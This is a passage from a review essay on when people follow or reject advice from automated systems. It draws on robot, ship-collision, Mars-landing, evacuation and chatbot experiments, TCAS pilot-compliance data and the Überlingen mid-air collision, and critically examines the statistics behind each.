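| Message from the faulty robot | Overall compliance | Correct decisions | Compliance with right advice (estimate) | Compliance with wrong advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 74% | 72% | 78% | 57% |
| With two sensor readings | 77% | 74% | 81% | 59% |
| With three sensor readings | 82% | 87% | 91% | 34% |
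| With confidence | 85% | 92% | 96% | 28% |

Overall compliance did not differ significantly between the messages. But the estimates suggest that giving three sensor readings or a confidence figure raised compliance with right advice and roughly halved compliance with wrong advice. The exact values are uncertain because a team that started again saw some buildings twice. The direction is more certain, because if people decided correctly more often than they complied, they must have rejected more than half of the wrong advice, whatever the error rate.

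Two sensor readings made little difference because they didn't help participants decide what to do. When the faulty camera detected no gunmen, they could not tell whether there were none or the camera had missed them. The microphone gave them a way to check, because an unfriendly conversation was a reason to put on the gear even if the camera showed nothing. They also found out after entering each building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn which sensor to doubt.

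When the faulty robot was wrong, its sensors often disagreed, which lowered its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a participant might learn to reject any assessment below, for example, 75%. But a single cut-off would treat "safe" and "danger" messages alike. If starting again takes ten minutes, the gear is worth wearing whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. A participant should then accept "safe" only when confidence is above 90%, but put on the gear after a "danger" message at almost any level of confidence.

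Expressing doubt may also make people less likely to follow good advice. Participants followed the always-right robot 93% of the time when it gave only its assessment and 88% when it also stated its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Another reason for caution is that the groups were not all tested together. The researchers added the two more successful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had failed. Also, all 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. If those people were less attentive than the rest, excluding them would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

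### Explaining a rule and showing confidence

Another way to give reasons is to tell operators in advance what a system takes into account. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, did this with Caskade, a decision aid for avoiding collisions at sea. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students each steered a ship through 40 simulated encounters with another vessel. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to respond. Caskade was right in 28 of its 32 recommendations to turn and in all eight of its recommendations to stay on course.

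The researchers had taught the students a basic rule of the sea, to turn right and pass behind the other ship. They also told them that Caskade took into account this rule, the distance between the ships and the efficiency of the manoeuvre. Caskade sometimes recommended a left turn despite the rule, and students might be more willing to accept this if they knew that it had taken the rule into account.

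In a second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade's turn advice was right only 24 times out of 32. Half the students also saw its confidence in each recommendation.

| Advice | Followed, experiment 1 | Followed, experiment 2, no confidence shown | Followed, experiment 2, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, correct | 72% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Turn, wrong | 68% | 51.3% | 60.6% |
| Stay on course (always correct) | 74.6% | 84.8% | 86.4% |

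In the first experiment, students followed Caskade's wrong advice about turns almost as often as its correct advice, so knowing what Caskade considered seems to have done little to help them recognize its errors. The main evidence that it helped at all is that students followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in a 2020 study by Wickens and colleagues. But the researchers had changed Caskade's algorithm as well as the instructions, so the difference could be due to different advice rather than a better explanation. The comparison is also limited because each student in the new experiment saw only four errors.

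It's also unclear whether the explanation raised compliance with correct advice. Students followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, which Pharmer and colleagues present as an improvement on 48% in 2020. But elsewhere they give the 2020 figure for left turns as 63%. If the two 2020 figures cover the same kind of trial, there may have been no improvement.

Showing Caskade's confidence had no significant effect on compliance with either right or wrong advice. Students who saw it followed more of the wrong advice, but the groups were too small to show whether this was due to chance. The number was less useful here than in the robot study. A student with no strong view about which way to turn should follow advice that is more likely to be right than wrong. Caskade's stated confidence was never below 65%, so such a student never had a reason to reject the advice. In the robot task,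 a modest fall in confidence that a building was safe could make it worth putting on the gear.

Caskade's accuracy also varied more than its confidence figures did. On the hardest problems it showed 65% to 69% confidence and was right 7 times out of 12. On the easiest it showed 75% to 80% and was always right. Students seem to have noticed the difference without the numbers, since they followed 81% of recommendations on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. If they could already see that a problem was difficult, a lower confidence figure added little.

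Rejecting Caskade's wrong advice may not have made the ships safer. In the second experiment, ships passed about 21 pixels apart when students rejected wrong advice and 56 to 58 pixels apart when they followed it. The researchers judged advice by distance, efficiency and the rule together, so a recommendation could be wrong overall and still keep the ships further apart. The 68% is therefore a doubtful measure of harmful over-reliance.

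Caskade's advice to stay on course is the closest thing in these experiments to a separate test of "safe, proceed". Students rejected it about as often as correct turn advice in the first experiment, and less often in the second. When they turned anyway, they roughly doubled the distance between the ships but took a needless detour. The rejection rates give no sign that students were warier of "safe" messages. However, the comparison is rough, because a student who rejected advice to turn right might have turned left instead of ignoring the danger.

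### Seeing the situation first

Operators may judge advice better if they have looked at the situation before receiving it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this with a simulated Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants acted as a spacecraft commander and decided whether a probe should land or abort. They all saw six charts of the planned descent, including heating and acceleration. Some also saw contextual information: the positions of navigation satellites, nearby dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.

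Each participant made an initial decision, saw whether an "AI Mission Computer" recommended landing, and then made a final decision. The computer's advice was scripted. It was always right for the first 90 participants. For another 90, it was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves.

When the advice was always right, people's final agreement with it averaged about 90%, whether or not they had seen the context. Those who had not seen the context often disagreed at first and then changed their minds, while those who had were more likely to agree from the start.

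Context helped more when the computer could be wrong. It significantly reduced final agreement with wrong advice, to around 40%, while agreement with right advice tended to rise. People who had seen the context were therefore better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but they also reported more effort and mental demand.

Part of this benefit may have come from the computer's risk rating rather than from people's own understanding. Participants who saw the context also saw whether the computer rated the conditions as risky, and that rating was always right. If the computer rated the conditions as risky but recommended landing, the contradiction alone was a reason for doubt. Srivastava and colleagues also designed the errors so that novices could detect them, and a real system's errors may be harder to spot.

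*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared giving people task context with explaining the recommendation. The 180 participants received context, a one-sentence explanation, both or neither. A typical explanation described two or three charts as looking risky. When the recommendation was wrong, the charts cited in the explanation were ambiguous or contradicted the advice.

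Final decisions were correct about 70% of the time with no help and about 80% with any of the three kinds of help. Those three did not differ significantly from one another, and overall agreement with the computer did not differ significantly across the four groups.

We can use these averages to estimate how much over-reliance fell. If people without help accepted 90% of the right recommendations, they must have accepted about 60% of the wrong ones to be correct 70% of the time. With help, they accepted around 40% of the wrong ones, so they would have had to accept about 93% of the right ones to be correct the reported 80% of the time. If these estimates are right, most of the gain came from rejecting more of the wrong recommendations.

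People who received only an explanation changed their decisions to match the computer's slightly more often than people who saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh interpret this as greater reliance on the computer. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for differences in how often people made such changes, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than reported. They also reused data from the earlier experiments for the group that saw only the context and the group that had no help.

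### Which reasons help people reject errors

The explanations in the Mars task probably helped because people could compare them with the charts. If an explanation cited a chart as evidence of danger and the chart looked fine, people could see the error. Operators can't do this when an explanation cites something they cannot see, and such an explanation may persuade them equally well whether the advice is right or wrong.

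More detail can also encourage people to accept bad advice. In two US Army experiments reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions complacently, but adding ambiguous information made them more likely to do so. When they also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference, although ambiguous information still seemed to encourage complacency.

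People can be more likely to follow advice that matches a familiar rule, whether or not the advice is correct. Caskade's students followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right, as the rule advised, and 61% of correct recommendations to turn left. In the second experiment, they also followed wrong advice more often when it told them to turn right (54% against 46%), though that difference is too small to be sure of. Justifying every recommendation with a well-known rule might therefore raise compliance without helping operators find the mistakes.

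The reasons that raised compliance mainly with correct advice were different when the advice was wrong, and they gave people grounds to choose another action. The robot's three sensor readings, its confidence, and the context in the Mars task all did both. Caskade's confidence was lower when it was more likely to be wrong, but rarely gave students a good reason to reject its advice. In the robot study, two sensor readings gave people more information but left them just as unsure about the gear.

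### Orders, suggestions and bare findings

None of these experiments compared an order ("put on your gear") with a suggestion or a bare finding ("there may be gunmen inside"). The robot study comes closest, because its two-sensor message included advice about wearing gear, while its three-sensor and confidence messages did not. Participants did better with the messages that lacked this advice, but those messages also contained more useful information, so we can't conclude that the advice itself did harm.

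There is still a good reason to give operators the finding as well as the recommendation. The robot's "safe" depended on both the probability of danger and how its designers weighed the teammate's health against delay. If they had given health less weight, the same sensor readings could have produced "safe" more often. A teammate who also hears that there is a 20% chance of gunmen inside can decide whether saving a minute is worth the risk, instead of accepting the designers' trade-off without seeing it.

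But findings and reasons take time to absorb, and the participants in the Mars task had as long as they wanted. Nayyar (2020) raises this problem for robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency. An explanation might persuade people to follow the robot, but listening to it could delay their escape. For that reason, human emergency workers learn to avoid conversation.

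## Emergencies and time pressure

A fire gives people little time to decide, however calm the alarm sounds. This time pressure could raise or lower compliance. An operator who can't check a recommendation before the deadline may accept it. That can be reasonable, since checking stops being worthwhile once the delay does enough harm, as the first section's calculation showed. But people in a hurry also fall back on habit and on their own first judgement. Someone who always leaves a building by the front door may head for it without glancing at a sign that points the other way.

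A deadline should raise compliance with right and wrong advice alike if people accept advice because they can't check it, and lower compliance with both if they fall back on habit. It can also leave operators too little time to carry out advice they have accepted, which can be mistaken for rejection. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to compare people with and without a deadline and include some wrong advice, but few studies do both.

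### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

A staged fire provides striking evidence of compliance in an emergency. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the true purpose of the research. They asked each volunteer to follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, where the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article.

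A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

While the volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through had exit signs and was in another direction.

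All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to refuse. Thirteen is a small group, but all of them would be unlikely to follow if the true rate were much below 75%. The result also goes against habit, because people leaving a building often ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know.

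It is less clear that following the robot was a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in through, so a careful person with no robot might also have looked for another way out. The smaller trials that followed, in which the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, give better evidence of excessive compliance. Volunteers questioned the robot, but some still obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

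The experiment also had no condition without smoke, so we can't tell whether the emergency made people follow the robot or whether they would have followed it anyway.

Participants in the smoke experiment may have followed the robot because they didn't believe the fire was real. Wagner, who helped run the experiment, admits in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency when people know they are in an experiment, and that word of the trick can spread quickly around a university. A volunteer who believed the smoke was part of the study risked nothing by following the robot, and may have thought it was the cooperative thing to do.

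The volunteers may instead have been deferring to the experimenters. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure". A reader's comment below a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), suggests more simply that the robot stood in for the person who had told the volunteers to follow it. This seems likely, but it may matter less in practice. Whoever installed such robots in a building would presumably also tell the occupants to follow them, so the robots would have some of the same authority in a real fire. The objection that the volunteers did not believe the emergency was real is more damaging, since people in a real fire would have something to lose.

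### The same question on a screen

The group's computer simulations produced different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze that represented an evacuation, and let them choose whether to use a robot as a guide. A related technical report, Robinette and Wagner's *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), found that trust fell significantly after the robot failed once.

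A later virtual study added a crowd because people may be more inclined to follow other people than a robot, as Nayyar and Wagner (2020) point out in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, sometimes making mistakes on the way. When the emergency began, the robot offered to take the participant to an exit on the right. In some versions, a crowd ran to the left. One kind of robot led the participant all the way to the exit, while the other pointed the way to a second robot further on. Wagner reports the share of participants who followed.

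| What the participant had seen | Robot led the way | Robot pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | under 12% | 3% |

For the robot that led the way, an earlier mistake reduced compliance by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by more than 33 with one. Distrust seems to have mattered most when people had someone else to follow. The volunteers in the smoky hallway had nobody else to follow, which may partly explain why the robot's mistakes made no difference there.

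It can't be the whole reason. If the true compliance rate in the hallway had been 60%, as in the matching virtual condition, the chance that all 13 people would follow a robot they had seen fail would have been about one in 770. Something else about the physical experiment raised compliance, possibly the smoke, the real robot or the experimenters' presence.

Physical robots don't always persuade so many people. Wagner knows of only one other test of a real robot with human evacuees, by Boukas and colleagues in 2015, and that robot persuaded about 12% of them. Wagner says the group's own attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments had "mixed results". In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) also report that some of their experiments conflict with their risk-based account of trust. The 100% figure is therefore a poor guide to what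 people will do in other buildings.

### A 30-second limit on AI advice

None of the robot studies varied how much time participants had. Shaw and Nave (2026) did in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with an AI chatbot as the adviser. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Their participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

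In the second of three experiments, 228 people had 30 seconds per question, with a visible countdown, and 257 had no time limit. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot. The figures for following its advice cover only the questions on which people consulted it.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
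| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Answered correctly without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The time limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed right advice less often, but the limit's effects on right and wrong advice did not differ significantly. Some of that drop may be an artefact of the scoring. Shaw and Nave marked a question wrong if time ran out. If they also counted it as advice not followed, people who meant to accept the chatbot's answer but ran out of time would appear to have rejected it.

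Gupta (2026) gives a very different figure in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily. He writes that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people giving in to the AI when it was wrong, as opposed to rejecting its answer. The number is in the paper, but it doesn't mean that people followed the faulty AI three times as often.

It comes from an analysis that pools all three experiments and includes only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer from it. Shaw and Nave sorted the answers into three groups. The middle column of this table is an estimate calculated from the changes they report.

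| When the chatbot was wrong, people | No limit (estimate) | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| followed it | 76% | 80% |
| rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The tripled odds compare the first row with the second and leave out the third. Without the limit the ratio is 76 to 18, or about 4. With it the ratio is 80 to 6.2, or about 13, which is three times as high. Almost all of the change comes from the fall in correct rejections, while the share of people who followed the chatbot rose by about four points. Shaw and Nave put the odds ratio at 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true figure could be close to no effect or far above three. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the earlier table, perhaps because the pooled analysis leaves out questions that timed out.)

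People in a hurry therefore resisted wrong advice nearly as often as people with more time, but were much less likely to then find the right answer. Advising them to be more sceptical would do little good unless they also had a quick way to work out what to do instead.

When the chatbot was right, using it seemed to reduce the accuracy people lost under the time limit. On those questions, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% among participants who consulted it at least twice, and from 51.5% to 34.0% among those who hardly used it. But participants chose how often to consult it, and the frequent users already trusted AI more. Trust also predicted whether people followed the chatbot, and the time limit did not measurably change that relationship.

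The evidence from medicine is thinner. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with help from an AI, and made half of the 560 estimates under time pressure. Their average reliance on the AI, scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under pressure. If the score is the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's that people closed, someone who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle on about 50% without time pressure and 51% with it. The averages combine responses to good and bad advice, so they don't show whether the extra reliance did harm.

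No clinical study appears to have shown doctors rejecting AI advice because time was short. *How Performance Pressure Influences* (2024) found that pressure improved people's use of AI advice with some kinds of explanation and worsened it with others, but it studied pressure to perform well, which need not involve a deadline.

A deadline also makes one remedy for over-reliance harder to use. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that showing people the AI's advice only after they have made their own decision reduces over-reliance but slows them down. The simulated Mars landing used a similar order, with people judging the situation before they saw the recommendation. The delay may be acceptable when 30 seconds are available, but a pilot on a collision course has about five seconds.

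### Climb or descend, within seconds

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and warns pilots in two steps. A traffic alert prepares the pilots and helps them spot the other aircraft. The system then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit their vertical speed, for example by climbing, descending or levelling off.

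*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), written for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, describes how pilots are expected to respond to a collision-avoidance advisory. The pilot should react to a first advisory within 5 seconds, then change the aircraft's vertical speed at 0.25g, a quarter of gravitational acceleration. An aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. Eight seconds after the advisory, it has descended only about 40 feet, even if the pilot responds as expected. It then descends 25 feet every second, so a pilot who spends four extra seconds searching the sky loses about 100 feet of separation.

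Michalski and Drozdowski examined a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe and found 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years. Few pilots receive enough advisories to build a habit of obeying them, so the habit has to come almost entirely from training.

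The researchers then examined the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports that, eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were flying 38% of them correctly and had not followed nearly 24%, while in 33% of cases the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

Judging compliance after eight seconds can understate how well pilots respond. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the crew to descend, it will still be climbing slightly eight seconds later even if the pilot responds exactly as expected. A strict count may therefore record the pilot as having done the opposite of what TCAS advised. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and they also checked compliance at 12 and 16 seconds. Compliance was markedly better overall at 12 seconds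 than at eight, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly, and twice as many overreacted.

According to FlightGlobal, correct compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the orders lasted. Even with a "generous" margin, about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

Other measurements show much higher compliance. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up advisories. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of experimental runs, but on average complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. Measured compliance therefore depends heavily on whether a brief lapse counts as a failure.

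Compliance appears to help. In the radar data, aircraft whose pilots followed the advisory correctly passed each other with more vertical distance than TCAS would otherwise have predicted, and distances shrank when pilots did not follow it. But none of the incidents in the earlier study led to an accident, although roughly 200 of the pilots had responded wrongly, so pilots who learn from experience alone may conclude that ignoring an advisory is harmless. Obeying is still worthwhile even if only a tiny share of advisories would have ended in a collision, because so many lives are at stake.

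### Why pilots depart from the advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons, and radar can't show what a pilot intended. Some of the failures were probably misunderstandings. Older versions of TCAS told pilots to "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", which meant to climb or descend less steeply. OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, writes that in many cases crews increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1, which European rules now require, tells pilots to level off.

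Training has gaps too. The *TCAS RA Survey* on the aviation safety site SKYbrary reports that pilots practise the rarer and more demanding advisories only around 30% of the time. These include the crossing climb, which takes an aircraft up through the other one's altitude. About 5% of the pilots involved in events where a crew did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. This suggests that many departures from the advisory have little to do with distrust, since a pilot who trusts the system completely can still manoeuvre the wrong way.

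Pilots also deliberately depart from an advisory when they can see the other aircraft. American crews may do so if they have definitely identified it and can keep safely clear, or if they believe that complying would endanger the flight. This looks like good practice by the standards of the first section, since the pilot has evidence that the system lacks. But a pilot may pick out the wrong aircraft at a glance. And when TCAS has given both crews an advisory, the other aircraft is about to change course, so its present position is a poor guide to where it will be in fifteen seconds.

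Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, took a stricter view in its report on the Überlingen collision. A pilots' forum thread, *Investigation Report May 2004*, reproduces a passage in which the BFU argued that checking with the controller or with other instruments would defeat the system's purpose, because the time left could be too short to avoid a collision. It wanted pilots to follow a single procedure of complying without delay and then telling the controller.

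### The Überlingen collision

Just before midnight local time on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging over southern Germany. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to avoid the Boeing, an instruction that SKYbrary says came at about the same time.

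AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*, an early trade-press account, says that the Tupolev's crew did not answer the controller's first instruction. The controller repeated it 14 seconds later, and the crew acknowledged it and descended. About half a minute after that, the two aircraft collided near Überlingen. The FAA's page *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 people on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing, all of whom died.

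The crew rejected the system's recommendation and obeyed the controller, whose instructions pilots follow on every flight, rather than relying on their own judgement. Time pressure thus had both of the predicted effects at once, since the crew had no time to find out which of the two conflicting orders was right and followed the more familiar source. This is an interpretation. Nobody could ask the crew, and the controller's repetition of the instruction may have influenced them more than habit did.

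TCAS coordinates its advisories, so what one crew should do depends on what the other crew is doing, which the usual calculations about false alarms leave out. If one aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute and the other descends at the same rate, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 feet a second. If one crew does nothing, it grows by 25. If both descend at that rate, it doesn't grow at all, even though one crew is following its advisory. Coordinated advisories are the exception, however. In 84% of the encounters in the European radar data, only one aircraft received an advisory.

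The rules at the time did not settle which order took priority. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that a Eurocontrol official said pilots should follow the advisory, and that the training guidance had gone to all states in 1997. A Russian transport official replied that the European training rules stated no priority and left the decision to the captain. The final report found the international regulations ambiguous but aimed most of its criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably have read as putting the controller first.

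Japan asked for a clear rule in the same month, after investigating a near-collision between two of its own airliners. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, amended its regulations so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Such a rule relieves the crew of a decision they have no time to make. It also makes each crew more predictable to the other, which good individual judgement could not do.

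But pilots still flew many advisories incorrectly in the radar data from about seventeen years later, so confusion over priority can't have been the only cause. Pritchett and Fleming tested three remedies. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but training was effective, and having the aircraft respond automatically made full compliance more common. Airbus now offers a similar function, in which the autopilot flies the advisory or the flight director shows the pilots how to fly it.

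Pilots can still choose to take over from automation. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automatic response greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs. Pilots may have intervened because the aircraft was climbing towards the altitude of the traffic it was supposed to avoid, a manoeuvre many of them would rarely have practised.

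## Stakes, workload and the kind of mission

A pilot on a collision course has a great deal to lose, only seconds to decide and perhaps an unfamiliar manoeuvre to fly. Any of these could explain why the pilot follows or departs from the advisory, so accidents and radar recordings are poor evidence of which matters. Experiments can change fewer factors at a time. Besides deadlines, researchers have varied the stakes (how much harm a wrong decision does), the workload (how much else needs the operator's attention), the complexity of the situation, and the character of the task, such as whether it is serious or playful.

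### Stakes

Higher stakes may make people more willing to obey a warning, but they can also be a reason to check it first. In the first section's example, a missed danger cost 50, a needless action 5, delay 5 and a check 1. The table shows how the two thresholds for the probability of danger move when some of these costs rise tenfold.

| What becomes ten times as costly | Ignore the warning below | Comply at once above |
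|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 2.2% | 40% |
| A missed danger | 0.2% | 40% |
| A missed danger and a needless action | 0.2% | 89% |
| A missed danger and delay | 0.2% | 7% |

If only a missed danger becomes more harmful, the operator should check faint warnings that weren't worth checking before, but has no new reason to comply without checking. The operator should check almost everything if a needless action would also do more harm, as when the treatment for a suspected disease is major surgery rather than a tablet, or when the action is a military strike. Of these changes, only greater harm from delay makes it right to comply sooner. For an operator who can't check, the break-even probability stays at 9% if both errors become ten times as harmful.

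Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, tested whether people check more when a task sounds more dangerous. The 72 students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3 using coloured cues, much as in the first section's experiment, and saw each picture for one second. This time they could answer immediately or give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

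The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and told the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Each student also had one of three systems.

| System | "Target" cues that were right | "No target" cues that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% |

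Students re-checked more often when the task was presented as cancer screening than when it was presented as tissue sorting, but the presentation made little difference with two of the three systems. Users of the third, which was prone to false alarms, re-checked more than any other group in the cancer version and less than any other in the tissue version.

The cancer story also increased re-checking of "no target" cues more than of "target" cues, as one would expect if people were worried about missing a tumour. This is evidence that people can be warier of "safe" messages than of "danger" messages, although neither the reconnaissance robot nor the Caskade experiments showed any sign of this.

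However, the students had no more to lose in the cancer version. In both versions, a correct answer scored 20 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 2 points to check raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Someone trying to maximize points should have re-checked equally often in both. The experiment therefore shows how a feeling of risk affects checking, and real consequences might have a larger or different effect.

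The result is also fragile. There were about 12 students for each combination of story and system, and the test for whether the story's effect depended on the system gave a p-value of 0.0498, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The colours of the cues also changed with the story, from red and green bars in the cancer version to two shades of blue in the tissue version. Red may have made students more careful by itself, in which case some of the effect comes from signalled urgency rather than stakes.

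Students also re-checked "no target" cues more often with the neutral system, whose two cues were equally accurate, even when they were only sorting tissue. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute this to a general reluctance to miss things. A simpler explanation is that a student who spots a 3 in the picture knows the answer, but one who doesn't may have overlooked it in the one second available.

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment supports the idea that higher perceived risk can make people verify more, at least with a system that often raises false alarms. But they did not analyse compliance itself. Each extra check replaced an immediate decision, which could have been to accept the cue or to reject it. We also don't know how often the second look led students to the right answer.

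### Workload

Checking a warning is a greater burden for a busy operator, because it takes attention from other tasks. If the loss from a check in the first section's example were more than about 3.4 instead of 1, complying at once would be better than verifying a warning that is true 16% of the time. But acting on a warning can take attention too. In the simulated chemical plant, every click on "repair" took time away from ordering chemicals. A heavy workload should therefore raise compliance when following the advice saves the operator work, and may lower it when following the advice adds work.

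Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied advice that reduces people's workload if they follow it. Seventeen US Army aviators, averaging almost 2,200 flight hours, did four computer tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked. If their performance on a task fell below a certain level, a prompt could also suggest handing it over.

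Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation. The researchers also varied the order of easy and hard phases. They treated three measures of behaviour separately. They use "reliance" to mean the time that the automation was switched on, whereas Meyer uses it to mean taking no precaution when a system gives no warning.

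| Measure | What it counts | What predicted it | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Switching automation on without a prompt | Type of task | Trust |
| Compliance | Switching it on after a prompt | Self-rated workload | Trust, type of task |
| "Reliance" | Time with automation on | Delegation and, less strongly, compliance | Trust, reliability, order of difficulty |

Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Their compliance with prompts rose with workload: the average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Compliance did not differ measurably between tasks.

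This is the most direct evidence here that busy operators comply more, but it doesn't show that being busy made them comply. The aviators rated their workload at intervals during each trial, so some ratings may have come after they had accepted a prompt and begun supervising the automation. People who tend to find tasks demanding may also be more likely to accept help. A second statistical method, suited to small samples, also showed a link between workload and compliance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.036, compared with less than 0.001).

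The order of easy and hard phases had no significant effect on how much the aviators used the automation. This is not strong evidence against an effect of workload, because both orders mixed easy and hard phases. The difficulty levels were 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3 in one order and 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9 in the other. If the phases were equally long, the averages were 6 and 7.2, so each aviator's workload could have varied far more within a trial than between the two orders.

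Reliability made no significant difference either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators may have regarded both levels as good enough. Results from the simulated chemical plant support this, since participants responded to almost all alarms at both levels. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference in a five-minute trial, particularly because the researchers lowered reliability partly by varying how fast the automation responded. With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

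Aviators who switched the automation on without a prompt kept it on for more of the trial than those who waited for one. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people use automation more when they choose it themselves. The timing of the prompts may also explain the difference. Prompts came only after performance had dipped, so aviators who waited for one had less of the trial left and would have recorded less time with the automation on even if they liked it just as much.

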